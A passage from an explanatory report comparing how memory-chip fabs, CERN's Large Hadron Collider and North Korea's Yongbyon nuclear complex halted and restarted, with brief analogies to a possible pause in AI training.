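Memory makers tried the two milder options on a large scale after demand for phones and computers fell in 2022. Their two main products are DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and NAND flash, which keeps data without power. One company's chips are much like another's, so prices fall steeply when the industry makes too many.

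In November 2022 Micron, the largest American memory maker, announced a cut of about 20% in DRAM and NAND wafer starts, in a statement that TechPowerUp reproduced. In its *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022), Micron called the imbalance between supply and demand the worst in 13 years. By June 2023 the cut was approaching 30%, according to its *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023). The company had just reported a net loss of $1.9 billion on quarterly revenue of $3.75 billion, less than half that of a year earlier.

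Other memory makers also cut back. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, announced that it would start about 30% fewer wafers from October 2022. SK Hynix of South Korea planned to more than halve its investment in 2023 and to make fewer of its less profitable chips. Samsung, the largest memory maker, held out until April 2023, when it announced a production cut without giving its size.

Micron's accounts show some of what its idle capacity cost. A manufacturer normally spreads a factory's fixed costs over the goods it makes, but when output is abnormally low, it has to record part of those costs as an immediate expense. Micron recorded $222 million of these charges for the quarter that ended in August 2023, equal to 5% of its cost of goods sold, and $165 million for the next quarter.

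The cut cost Micron more than these charges show. Each chip it did make also cost more, and some of that extra cost went into the value of its unsold stock. In the 2023 financial year, Micron wrote down that stock by $1.83 billion because prices had fallen below the cost of production. The slump caused that loss, not the idle tools, but the loss explains why Micron was willing to pay to keep tools idle. Each extra wafer would have added to a stock of chips worth less than they had cost to make.

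The company also suspended bonuses and cut its investment for the year by more than 40%, to about $7 billion.

### How quickly output came back

By March 2024, 16 months after the first cut, Micron's main production lines were running at full capacity again. The remaining idle charges were small and mostly concerned older processes, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). The company returned to profit in the same quarter. The timing of the recovery depended mainly on when customers would buy more chips at higher prices, because Micron had no licence to recover and no long repairs to finish.

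Some of the old capacity never returned. During the slump, Micron had moved idle tools to its newest manufacturing processes, which need more steps per wafer, so the same tools could handle fewer wafers. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) called this reduction "structural" and warned that restoring the capacity would take a long time. In March 2024, the company expected its wafer capacity at the end of its financial year to be a low double-digit percentage below its 2022 peak.

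Memory output did not fall in line with the number of wafers, because the newer processes fit more data on each one. Micron shipped over 40% more DRAM, measured in bits, in the 2024 financial year than in 2023. Part of this came from stock built up during the slump, so the increase in shipments overstates the recovery in production.

Micron's revenue also rose quickly, from $15.5 billion in the 2023 financial year to $25.1 billion in 2024 and $37.4 billion in 2025. Over those two years it went from a loss of $5.8 billion to a profit of $8.5 billion. By 2025 it had too little capacity, because demand from AI was growing faster than the industry could increase supply. Micron's DRAM prices rose by more than 40% in a year.

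The shortage then became severe. The Star's *AI boom deepens global memory crunch* (January 2026) reported that SK Hynix had sold all the chips it would make that year and that customers had booked all of Micron's AI memory. The phone maker Oppo cut its shipment target by as much as 20%. Counterpoint Research had estimated that global phone shipments would fall by 2.1% in 2026 as memory became scarce and expensive.

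### Did the cuts cause the shortage?

Keeping its lines busy in 2023 would not by itself have let Micron make more chips in 2026, because it had filled its main lines again by early 2024, well before memory ran short. *Why 2026 Marks a Structural Shift in Tech Economics*, an analysis for investors, traces the shortage to the production cuts that followed the collapse in demand. That explanation is too simple if it refers to the idle lines.

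The missing investment is a better explanation. Lockwood, who writes about data storage, blames both manufacturers' reluctance to build new fabs after the glut and an unexpected surge in demand from AI. When a company postpones a fab during a slump, the effect comes years later. Micron began building a fab in Boise, Idaho, in October 2023 and at first expected output in early 2026. By 2025 it had moved the date to the second half of 2027.

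AI also raised the number of wafers needed for a given amount of memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Micron said in 2024 that the type of HBM then in use needed about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. Manufacturers that moved production to HBM therefore had much less capacity left to make memory for phones and computers.

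The slump probably made the shortage worse because it reduced both wafer capacity and spending on new fabs. The size of the effect is unknown, since it depends on what the companies would have built in a better market, and they might still have underestimated demand from AI. The effects of a temporary cut can evidently continue after it ends, even when the idle equipment is easy to restart.

In the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, some owners closed fabs permanently and sold the tools. Qimonda, a German memory maker, became insolvent in January 2009 and closed its fab in Richmond, Virginia. Texas Instruments bought tools from that fab for $172.5 million and used them to make a different kind of chip in Texas. Such a sale preserves the tools but makes the original fab much harder to reopen. An owner can also sell a working fab whole. Micron did this with its plant in Lehi, Utah, and received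 $888 million from the sale in the 2022 financial year.

### Building the shell and waiting to buy the tools

Texas Instruments installed Qimonda's tools in a fab in Richardson, near Dallas, whose shell it had finished in 2006 and left empty until late 2009. Tools make up most of the cost of a fab and lose value quickly, while the shell takes years to build and ages slowly. A company that builds only the shell can therefore wait for demand with relatively little money at stake. Waiting also let Texas Instruments buy its tools from a bankrupt company.

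Intel did something similar, without planning to, at Fab 42 in Chandler, Arizona, a $5 billion project it began in 2011. The building was complete by 2013, and in January 2014 Intel mothballed it with heating and ventilation in place but no production tools, according to bit-tech's *Intel announces plan to bring Arizona's Fab 42 online* (2017). Intel had expected its existing fabs to run at only about 80% of capacity, so it didn't need another, according to De Maesschalck's *Intel invests $7 billion to bake 7nm chips in Fab 42* (2017).

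In February 2017 Intel announced that it would spend another $7 billion to finish the fab. It was fully operational in 2020, about seven years after the shell was completed. Intel's head of manufacturing, Keyvan Esfarjani, said the company had waited until there was demand, and by then its products were in short supply, Evertiq reported.

Construction had taken about two years, and equipping the fab took more than three. The empty building therefore saved Intel at most two years once it decided to go ahead. More than three years is a long restart time for a facility that was undamaged and needed no nuclear regulator's approval, but Intel had avoided the expense of keeping billions of dollars' worth of tools idle.

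Waiting also let Intel use newer technology at Fab 42, which it had planned for its 14-nanometre process but opened with the more advanced 10-nanometre one. If Intel had installed the tools in 2014, it would have had to replace or adapt many of them. But building the shell early also carried a risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel had designed it for tools that handle 450 mm wafers, a size the industry never adopted.

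### What a sudden stop does

The winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021 forced several fabs to stop completely. NXP lost its electricity on 15 February, and then most of its gas and water. Two days later, *Texas power failures shut down chip factories* (King, 2021) reported that Samsung had also closed its Austin fab.

NXP had only hours to prepare for the outage. Backup generators kept the stored chemicals safe, and about 20 people stayed at each fab around the clock, some sleeping on cots. But the cleanrooms became far colder than their tools could tolerate, and copper pipes in the air-handling system burst. The air-handling units weren't designed to be replaced, so crews had to cut them out, open the roof and lower new ones in by crane, with less than 12 inches to spare. The Department of Energy had paid to heat the buildings at Portsmouth partly to avoid this kind of damage.

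The restart followed a fixed order:

1. The utilities came back in late February, and staff restored the safety systems, heating and cooling.
2. They spent several days testing the air for dangerous gases before most workers could return on 27 February.
3. Engineers powered up the tools, looked for damage and inspected the wafers left inside the fab.
4. They counted the particles in each tool and tested whether it could again process wafers accurately.
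5. Once the tools and the building met the quality standard, NXP resumed production and slowly raised output.

NXP had resumed initial operations by mid-March, about four weeks after the shutdown, and staff were still checking safety systems. A planned restart takes the company two weeks. The comparison is rough because NXP had no utilities for part of the four weeks, but the damage clearly added to the work.

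Samsung had more warning. Its power returned on 20 February, and a spokesperson said on 30 March that operations had been close to normal since the previous week, according to KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. The recovery therefore took five to six weeks, most of it after the power had returned. On 21 February, TrendForce analysts had expected the restart to take at least one more week, according to Woo's *Samsung's US Austin Factory Restart to Take at Least One More Week*.

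The shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers, and Samsung put the damage at 300 billion to 400 billion won. DCD, a magazine about data centres, converts this to $270 million to $360 million, or roughly $4,000 to $5,000 per affected wafer. ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* describes a four-week shutdown and quotes Han Seung-hoon, a senior vice president, who credited the advance notice for a faster recovery than Samsung had expected.

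### Renesas and the fire at Naka

A fire does more damage, because smoke contaminates the cleanroom and the burnt tools need replacing. On 19 March 2021 a fire broke out on the 300 mm production line at Naka, a Renesas fab north-east of Tokyo that made chips for cars. These chips were already scarce, so many other companies had a reason to help. At the peak, about 1,600 people a day came to help from equipment makers, builders and other firms, according to Evertiq's *Renesas resumes operations at fire damaged facility*.

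Workers cleaned the cleanroom at Renesas's Naka fab from the space under its floor to the ceiling and replaced the air filters. The cleanroom was running again on 9 April, three weeks after the fire, but without any production. Renesas restarted production on 17 April, 29 days after the fire, at just under 10% of the old capacity. It then aimed for 30% within about a week, 50% by the end of April and 100% by the end of May, as Evertiq's *Renesas’ Naka fab to return to 100% by the end of May* reported.

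The company missed the last target by more than three weeks. The line was at 88% at the end of May, according to Renesas (2021), and the final replacement tool, a polishing machine, had arrived only on 27 May. Asia Economy's *Fire at Automotive Semiconductor Factory* attributes the delay to the replacement of 23 tools. The line returned to full capacity on the evening of 24 June, day 97.

Customers had to wait longer, because the wafers a fab starts when it returns to full capacity still have to go through every production step. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) gave the third week of July as the expected date for normal shipments, about four months after the fire.

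Eleven days after the fire, Renesas' chief executive, Hidetoshi Shibata, said a return to normal production could take at least 100 days, according to AutoTechInsight's *Renesas could take about 100 days to reach normal production*. His forecast was more accurate than the company's later schedule, which assumed that every replacement tool would arrive on time. Holtec's target date for Palisades similarly assumed that repairs would uncover no further problems.

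### The Kumamoto earthquake of 2026

On the afternoon of 28 July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake stopped several fabs in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, which allows a fairer comparison of recovery times than accidents in different years and countries. Of Renesas' two fabs there, Nishiki was back at full capacity after three days (Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2026)). Renesas' *Update 5 (FINAL)* (2026) gives 23 August as the date for full capacity at the other, Kawashiri, 26 days after the earthquake. A nearby fab run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was back to normal within a week (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026)).

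| Fab | Cause of the stop | Time to first production | Time to full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas Nishiki | Earthquake, July 2026 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Renesas Kawashiri | Voltage drop, July 2022 | Up to 2 days | 6 days |
| TSMC Kumamoto | Earthquake, July 2026 | Up to 6 days | Up to 7 days |
| Renesas Kawashiri | Earthquake, July 2026 | 7 days | 26 days |
| Samsung Austin | Loss of power and water, February 2021 | About 4 weeks | 5 to 6 weeks, to near normal |
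| Renesas Naka | Fire, March 2021 | 29 days | 97 days |

Practice seems to help fabs restart faster. Sony's image sensor fab in Kumamoto took three and a half months to recover from earthquakes in 2016. When another earthquake struck in 2026, Sony began a staged restart after a week and expected the fab to be back to normal by mid-August, according to Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility after earthquake* (2026). Jiji Press' *Chip Plants in Quake-Hit Kumamoto Restarting Operations* (2026) attributes the faster recovery to Sony's existing rules for checking the site and repeated staff drills. It also notes that the damage was lighter than in 2016, so preparation does not explain all of the improvement.

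Every fab in the table had its workforce waiting to return and customers waiting for its chips. None had been idle long enough for its technology to become obsolete or its suppliers to leave. The recovery times show how long inspection, repair and requalification take when the owner is in a hurry and has money available. A fab that had been closed for several years would take far longer to restart.

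### Who decides when to restart

Renesas and Samsung wanted their fabs running again as soon as possible. In a slump, the owner has to decide how many wafers to start, and Micron said stock levels and profitability were the main factors in its decisions.

Samsung's profits depended partly on what its competitors did. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM. When one of them cuts production, it bears the whole cost of its idle tools, while all three benefit from the higher price, so each does best if only the others cut. Samsung's late decision to cut production fits this incentive, although it may have expected demand to recover sooner.

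Competition law forbids the companies to agree on how much they will produce, so they have to learn about each other's plans from public statements. Micron told investors in its *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) that the market could recover faster if the industry cut production further and kept the cuts going well into 2024. Competitors could later compare a company's announcements with its quarterly accounts, which show its inventory and sometimes its charges for idle capacity. This check was slow and indirect, but a company that abandoned the cuts could gain only some sales before the others noticed and responded.

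The cuts ended once the resulting shortages had raised prices, which gave every company a reason to produce more. The same pressure would build up if a halt to AI training included limits on making AI chips. Micron spent about $7 billion on new plant and equipment in its 2023 financial year, and it planned to spend about $4.5 billion a quarter in 2026.

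## Particle accelerators: planned shutdowns, breakdowns and final closures

Physics laboratories schedule their particle accelerator shutdowns in advance, whereas chip makers cut production when prices fell and could not say how long the cuts would last. The accelerators usually stop every winter, and occasionally for several years, and the laboratories plan their budgets and staffing around the stops. The largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 km long and about 100 metres underground near Geneva. It belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which has 25 member states. Magnets steer two beams of protons around the ring in opposite directions, and the beams collide inside four large detectors.

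CERN has stopped the LHC for a few months, for over a year after an accident, and for two or more years to rebuild parts of it. Comparing these stops shows how the length and type of a halt affect the restart of the same machine.

### How the LHC restarts

The LHC's 1,232 main bending magnets have superconducting coils, which carry huge currents without electrical resistance as long as they stay extremely cold. CERN cools them with liquid helium to 1.9 K, or −271 °C. The ring has eight sectors, which crews can cool, test and repair separately. Apollonio, Bednarek and colleagues, in *Summary of the Post-Long Shutdown 2 LHC Hardware Commissioning Campaign*, give the time CERN planned for each sector before the 2022 restart, when the whole ring had been at room temperature:

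1. Crews cool the sector and check its electrical insulation and wiring (two weeks for the electrical checks).
2. They test the system that detects a failing magnet and protects it (one week).
3. They send current through every circuit, in rising steps (five weeks).
4. They train the main bending magnets, repeatedly raising the current until the magnets can hold it without losing superconductivity (eight weeks).

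Operators can then start beam commissioning, in which they circulate weak beams, adjust the machine and gradually raise the intensity.

The plan allowed 16 weeks per sector, not counting the cooling, and CERN could work on several sectors at once. The actual restart took much longer. Delprat, Bradu and colleagues (2024) report in *First results of the cryogenics operation from the LHC physics Run 3* that cooling began in October 2020 and took a year because six of the eight sectors had problems. Physics with proton beams resumed on 18 May 2022, about 19 months after cooling began.

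Small faults caused much of the delay. Magnets contract as they cool, and in two sectors this produced a short circuit. The repairs took 10.5 and 11 weeks, because a crew has to warm the whole sector before opening a magnet and then cool it again. A short circuit inside a coil took 20 weeks and a damaged diode took 18. In October 2021 a test with beam showed that a bent metal contact was obstructing the pipe in one of the repaired sectors, and CERN had to warm that sector a second time. A full campaign has about 21,000 electrical tests, but the teams had to repeat about 17,000 of them and launched more than 41,000 in total.

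Helium was another constraint. The LHC needs about 150 tonnes, more than CERN can store, so CERN returns some of it to suppliers during a long shutdown. Before the 2022 restart, CERN took four and a half months to rebuild its stock and had to add 50 tonnes of new helium.

### Why a cold machine restarts faster

When the current in a magnet rises, magnetic forces push on the coil. A tiny movement of the wire causes friction, which releases heat. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger, 2016) puts this heat at 10 to 100 billionths of a joule, enough to make a small part of the coil lose superconductivity. This is called a quench. The protection system then spreads the heat through the magnet so that no single spot burns, and cuts the current. Once the magnet has cooled again, it can usually hold a higher current than before. CERN's *How to train your magnets* compares this to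 a runner building endurance.

Recovery from a quench takes about eight hours, so crews can do roughly two a day in each sector. They did about 600 before the 2022 restart.

CERN trained every magnet on a test bench before installing it, and expected most of them to keep their training. *LHC operation and the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade project* (Brüning and Zerlauth, 2025) describes it as a surprise that magnets lost considerable training after a sector was warmed and cooled again. Sector 23 trained very quickly in 2015, but after CERN had warmed it several more times, it needed 54 quenches in 2022 to reach a slightly higher energy than in 2015.

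Nobody has fully explained the loss. One plausible cause is that the metals and insulation in a magnet expand and contract by different amounts, so a coil may not return to exactly the position where it was stable. Todesco, a magnet specialist at CERN, said it was still unclear whether the magnets had deteriorated since their first tests.

The loss is only partial. In working slides from a CERN meeting, Verweij (2022) provisionally forecast 100 to 150 quenches after the next long shutdown, with 21 in the worst sector. At two quenches a day, retraining that sector would take less than two weeks. But each quench carries a small risk of damage. The coil and diode faults that delayed CERN by 20 and 18 weeks in 2021 both appeared after training quenches. CERN then lowered its target from 7 to 6.8 teraelectronvolts (TeV, a unit of particle energy) per beam to avoid further quenches.

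CERN avoids this problem in winter by keeping the magnets cold. It usually removes the helium from the tunnel and holds the sectors at about 20 degrees above absolute zero, which is warmer than in operation. If one magnet needs replacing, crews can warm just its sector, as they did in the winter of 2016–17.

The last such restart was the fastest. Operation for 2025 ended on 8 December, and the source that supplies the protons was running again on 5 January, according to Mikulec (2026), in *Accelerator Report*. The smaller accelerators that feed the LHC followed in a fixed order. MIT's *LHC delivers Stable Beams for the final year of Run 3* (2026) reports that beam commissioning took less than a month and that physics collisions resumed on 7 March. The whole stop lasted three months, whereas the restart that began in October 2020 took 19 months by itself. That restart took longer partly because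 it followed almost two years of heavy work. But a ring that stays cold also avoids cooling, most of the retraining and the faults that appear when magnets contract, so the LHC in winter is close to hot standby despite its temperature.

Maintaining this readiness takes electricity. At full power, the cooling system uses 36 megawatts. When the beams are off or weak, CERN can switch it to an economy mode that keeps the magnets at working temperature with 26 megawatts. Each pair of neighbouring sectors normally has two refrigerators. In economy mode, one cools the magnets of both sectors while the other runs at about half power and cools only the heat shields around them. Changing modes takes about 24 hours.

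A full year in economy mode would use about 230 gigawatt-hours, which would cost €23 million at an assumed price of €100 per megawatt-hour, excluding wages and maintenance. Holding the ring at 20 K presumably needs less power. CERN has returned the entire LHC to room temperature only three times since 2008, each time because people had to work inside it for years.

### The accident of September 2008

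Beams first went all the way around the LHC on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, with no beam in the machine, engineers were raising the current in the last sector they had to test when a soldered joint between two magnets failed and an electric arc punctured the helium enclosure.

The escaping helium built up so much pressure that it pushed magnets off their supports and in some places broke their anchors in the concrete floor. The sector lost six of its 15 tonnes of helium. The main damage covered about 700 metres, and soot and scraps of insulation spread much further along the beam pipes. Crews had to bring 53 magnets to the surface.

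The joint's resistance was several hundred times higher than it should have been. Engineers later found a sign of this in temperature readings from a few days before the accident, but nobody had noticed it at the time.

CERN estimated that the repairs would cost up to 15 million Swiss francs, plus 10 million to 20 million to replace the spare magnets it would use, according to Physics World's *LHC repairs under way*. At the time, the project leader, Lyn Evans, expected to use spares for only about 20 of the long bending magnets. Crews eventually removed 39, as well as 14 units with focusing magnets, so the final cost may have been higher. The top estimate, 35 million francs in total, was less than half a percent of the machine's 10 billion franc cost. CERN paid from its existing budget rather than asking its member states for more money, according to Swissinfo's *Big bill for Big Bang machine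 repair job*.

About 100 people worked on the repair. The last replacement magnet entered the tunnel on 30 April 2009, seven months after the accident (CERN, *Final LHC magnet goes underground*, 2009). Connecting the magnets, adding protection against a similar accident and testing the machine took until November, 14 months after the accident.

After the repair, CERN ran the LHC at 3.5 TeV per beam, half its design energy. During the repair, engineers had found soldering problems in about 15% of the high-current joints around the ring, and fixing them all would have kept the machine off for much longer. CERN judged that a joint could not fail in the same way at the lower energy. It raised the energy to 4 TeV in 2012 and repaired the joints in a shutdown that began in 2013. The LHC did not reach 6.5 TeV until 2015.

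The energy was lower partly because of the accident and partly because the magnets needed retraining. Engineers had found the magnet problem in early 2008, before the accident, and had cut the target for the first run from 7 TeV to 5 TeV to save time. The LHC has still never run at 7 TeV.

Restarting at reduced energy was a good decision. In July 2012, while the suspect joints were still in place, CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle the LHC had been built to find. CERN could restart before the full repair because engineers understood the fault well enough to calculate a safe limit. Otherwise, it would have had to wait for the repair or risk another accident.

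### The long shutdowns

CERN calls planned shutdowns "an integral part of the lifecycle" of accelerators in *The road to HiLumi* (2026), its page on the current shutdown. Crews can do maintenance, repairs and upgrades during the same shutdown, so they don't have to warm the ring separately for each job.

| Halt | Main work on the LHC | State of the ring | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, 2008–09 | Replacement of damaged magnets | Damaged sector warm | 14 months |
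| First long shutdown, 2013–15 | Repair of all the high-current joints | Warm | About 2 years |
| Second long shutdown, 2019–22 | Better insulation of the magnets' diodes, 19 bending magnets replaced | Warm | About 3 years |
| Winter stop, 2025–26 | Yearly maintenance | Cold | 3 months |
| Third long shutdown, 2026–30 | High-luminosity upgrade | Warm | 4 years planned |

The LHC's third long shutdown began on 29 June 2026, two days after the last beams. Its main purpose is to upgrade the collider to produce up to ten times as many collisions as the original design. When construction for the upgrade began in 2018, CERN estimated that materials would cost about 950 million Swiss francs. This is the cost of improving the machine, not of maintaining it while it is idle.

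Crews first evaporated the liquid helium and stored it, then warmed more than 36,000 tonnes of equipment with large heaters. CERN's *Ongoing upgrades on the road to HiLumi* (2026) gave 11 September as the target for reaching room temperature, more than ten weeks after the start. Dismantling began that month. Crews will replace 1.2 km of the accelerator, including 28 superconducting magnets beside the ATLAS and CMS detectors. The first of the new focusing magnets should enter the tunnel at the start of 2029, according to CERN's *The disconnection of the LHC has begun*.

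The electrical team tested each sector cold, monitored it during the warm-up and is testing it again at room temperature. At the end of the shutdown, the team will repeat the checks before, during and after cooling to find faults like those of 2021 as early as possible.

A long shutdown can also do damage. In some sectors, the lining of the beam pipe deteriorated while the ring was open to air during the second long shutdown. The lining now gives off more electrons when particles hit it, and these electrons heat the pipe. In 2023 operators left gaps in the beams to keep the heating within what the cooling system could handle. CERN plans to treat the surfaces during the current shutdown.

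Staff still have plenty of work during these years. Thousands of specialists from CERN and its partner institutes are working on the upgrade, while researchers analyse existing data and build new detectors. During the second shutdown, the cooling system alone required 4,000 maintenance tasks and 26,000 hours of work in the field. The system's managers also updated procedures and operator training, focusing on how to restart the cooling plants after a major failure.

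Operators of CERN's smaller accelerators will spend less time away from their beams than LHC operators will. CERN announced on 31 August 2026 that it had kept the smaller machines running until that day and planned to restart them in stages from 2028. The people who prepare beams for the LHC will therefore have had recent practice when it restarts in 2030, which operators at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had no chance to get before their restart.

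### Stopping early to save electricity

In autumn 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Europe was short of energy and electricity was expensive. CERN began its winter shutdown two weeks early, on 28 November, and decided to cut its accelerators' operating time by 20% in 2023.

CERN saved this power mainly by lengthening stops it had already planned. It was going to stop for the winter anyway, so ending the run two weeks early required no extra restart, whereas NXP would have to stop and restart a fab specifically to save power. Proton collisions resumed in the spring of 2023.

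CERN also grouped its periods of low demand together to use economy mode for longer. Delprat and colleagues estimate that this saved about 20 gigawatt-hours in 2022, or 7% of the cooling system's yearly consumption, without reducing the time for physics. CERN also used economy mode that August, when a fault in the equipment that accelerates the beams stopped the LHC for a month. The magnets stayed cold and the cooling system used less power during the repair.

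### Accelerators that closed for good

The LHC's tunnel once held another accelerator, the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP). CERN began studying the LHC as LEP's successor in 1983, before LEP was built. When CERN closed LEP in 2000, some physicists wanted to keep it running because they had seen possible signs of the Higgs boson, but a longer run would have delayed the LHC. CERN dismantled LEP and reused the tunnel and a refrigeration plant. It could not have brought LEP back without removing the LHC.

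The Tevatron, at Fermilab near Chicago, was the most powerful collider before the LHC. Fermilab shut it down on 30 September 2011. An advisory panel had recommended running it for three more years, at about $35 million extra a year, but the Department of Energy did not provide the money. Fermilab kept its smaller accelerators running for other experiments and converted equipment that had made the Tevatron's antiprotons into a source of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron.

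Much of the Tevatron's ring stayed in its tunnel after the closure, so a restart remained physically conceivable for a time. It would have made little scientific sense because the Tevatron, like an old fab, would have reopened behind its competitor, the LHC. Brüning and Zerlauth put all the data from such colliders before the LHC, mostly from the Tevatron, at about 11 inverse femtobarns, a measure of the number of collisions. The LHC delivered more than 11 times as much in 2024 alone, and at far higher energy.

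The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, made its last collisions in February 2026, after 25 years. Its two rings collided heavy atomic nuclei and protons. Brookhaven is replacing it with the Electron-Ion Collider, which will use the same tunnel, the existing chain of smaller accelerators and much of the old rings' magnet system. A new ring will supply electrons. Brookhaven expects to start the machine in the 2030s.

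RHIC's most valuable parts will therefore survive, but the collider cannot run again once the conversion has gone far enough, because it needed two rings for its ion beams. Reuse also gives the staff and the local community a reason to accept the closure.

### Why accelerator halts are usually orderly

The people working on the LHC knew when its third shutdown would start and roughly when it would end. CERN postponed the start by seven and a half months and lengthened the shutdown by about four months, but it announced the change almost two years before the shutdown, so groups could adjust their plans. Lamont's *Updated schedule for CERN's accelerators* gives the reasons. The new detectors for ATLAS and CMS were behind schedule, partly because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and drilling 28 shafts between the new underground galleries and the tunnel would take six months instead of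 two. CERN held readiness reviews in 2024, 2025 and May 2026, and the last found no obstacle to starting the shutdown, according to *The start of the LS3 in the LHC* (Tock, 2026).

Mnich (2024) warned in *Status of the Experiments* that this delay would mean extra costs for CERN and for the agencies that fund the detectors. CERN can absorb such costs more easily than most owners because its member states pay every year, whether or not the LHC is running, while an idle reactor or fab loses its income. Even a successful accelerator can close without steady funding, as the Tevatron did.

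After the 2008 accident, CERN still had its budget, its staff and a clear repair to make. It also had a rival, the Tevatron, which was looking for the Higgs boson too and gained more than a year in which the LHC produced no data. That may have added to the pressure to restart at half energy instead of repairing every joint first. By 2026 the Tevatron had been closed for 15 years, and no other machine could do the LHC's work during a shutdown. An AI company that stopped training while its rivals continued would be closer to CERN's position in 2008 than in 2026.

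Even where several laboratories run similar machines, they may try to time their shutdowns so that researchers still have a machine to use. The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, uses an accelerator to produce X-rays for visiting scientists. It told them that under a new schedule, its long shutdown would be less likely to overlap with the return to full operation of another American X-ray source, which was then being upgraded.

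## Yongbyon and Iran's centrifuges: halts that rivals had to verify

North Korea and Iran agreed to halt facilities that could make material for nuclear weapons, so their adversaries needed assurance that the facilities were off and would not be restarted in secret. Other laboratories need no such assurance when CERN switches off the LHC. The agreements also had to cover matters that an ordinary owner decides alone, such as whether staff may maintain the idle plant and what happens to the material it has already made.

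North Korea has twice halted plutonium production at its Yongbyon nuclear complex and later resumed it. From 1994 to 2002 it kept the plants intact under seal. From 2007 to 2009 it also removed or cut some of their parts.

### How Yongbyon makes plutonium

Yongbyon's main source of plutonium is a small reactor, usually called the 5 MWe reactor after its intended electrical output. It uses natural uranium, so North Korea could fuel it without an enrichment plant. In its graphite core, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) puts the reactor's maximum output at 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly one bomb's worth. Operators normally run its 8,000 fuel rods for about three years, then replace them all.

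The plutonium is still mixed with uranium and highly radioactive waste when the rods come out. They cool in a pool for several months before going to the reprocessing plant. Workers there chop up the rods, dissolve them in nitric acid and use a solvent to draw out the plutonium and uranium, according to Alvarez (2003), who visited Yongbyon for the US government in 1994. The first stages take place in hot cells, concrete chambers that shield the staff from radiation. A separate plant makes new fuel rods.

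North Korea cannot leave spent fuel in the pool indefinitely because the rods' metal casing corrodes in water, and this caused problems during both halts.

### The freeze of 1994 to 2002

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two modern power reactors. The freeze covered the 5 MWe reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, sealed equipment and monitored the site continuously.

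The most urgent task was to secure the 8,000 spent rods that North Korea had unloaded that spring. *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal, 2003) says they held 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for five or six weapons. The rods were already corroding in murky water. American contractors and North Korean workers cleaned them and sealed them in about 400 steel cans filled mostly with argon, and the IAEA put seals on the racks. The work cost about $20 million and finished in October 1997. The rods were supposed to leave the country eventually, but they were still in the pool when the agreement collapsed.

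North Korea could maintain the facilities it had frozen. The director of Yongbyon, Ri Hong Sop, later told American visitors that his staff had looked after the 5 MWe reactor throughout the freeze. Wolfsthal wrote that nobody had maintained the reprocessing plant, but *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities* (Albright and Brannan, 2007) reports that the IAEA observed maintenance there as well as at the reactor. The second account fits better with how soon the reprocessing plant was working again. North Korea did neglect the fuel plant, probably because it already had a large stock of new rods, and the sections that used corrosive chemicals fell into disrepair after about a year.

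In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The United States stopped the oil shipments in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December. It restarted the reactor in January 2003, using fuel rods it had made before the freeze. Alvarez had assumed that the freeze ruled out repairs and so expected a slow start. Only one rod's casing ruptured in the first year.

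### Why the stored fuel mattered most

North Korea could get plutonium faster from the old fuel rods stored in cans than by restarting the reactor. Wolfsthal estimated that emptying the cans would take one to six months. North Korea later announced that it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods in the first half of 2003. Hecker (2007), in *Technical considerations for DPRK’s nuclear dismantlement*, estimated that they yielded about 25 kg of plutonium, enough for four to six weapons.

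Operators unloaded the restarted reactor's new fuel in March 2005, and the reprocessing plant worked on it from June to December, probably recovering 10 to 14 kg of plutonium. North Korea had obtained about twice as much from the stored rods roughly two years earlier. Negotiators had stopped the reactor but left those rods on the site, much as an AI company might stop training but keep the saved weights of its latest model.

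The fuel also shows how much of their ability to verify inspectors can lose in a short absence. North Korea had let them weigh each rod and confirm that it was radioactive, but not record its detailed radiation signature. Wolfsthal pointed out that if inspectors had returned in early 2003 and found the cans full, they could not have proved that the rods inside were the original ones. They would have had to rely on clues such as damaged bolts and disturbed silt.

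### The reactors that North Korea could not save

The freeze had a more lasting effect on the two unfinished reactors, which were designed for 50 and 200 MWe. By Wolfsthal's figures, they could together have produced about 276 kg of plutonium a year, 46 times as much as the small reactor. Ri told visitors that the 50 MWe reactor had been within a year of completion in 1994, though Wolfsthal thought it had been several years away.

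Nobody preserved either reactor during the freeze. In 2005 Ri still hoped to finish the 50 MWe reactor with much of its original equipment. A year later his staff were trying to remove rust from the steel, and factories elsewhere in the country were struggling to supply parts. After a visit in August 2007, American experts concluded that neither reactor was worth saving. By November 2010 North Korea was tearing down the 50 MWe reactor.

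The seals on the small reactor kept it shut for eight years, until North Korea removed them. Neglect of the large reactors kept the country's plutonium output low long after the agreement had ended. Neglect was so effective partly because the reactors were unfinished and North Korea's industry was weak, whereas a richer country could have started construction again.

### The disablement of 2007 and 2008

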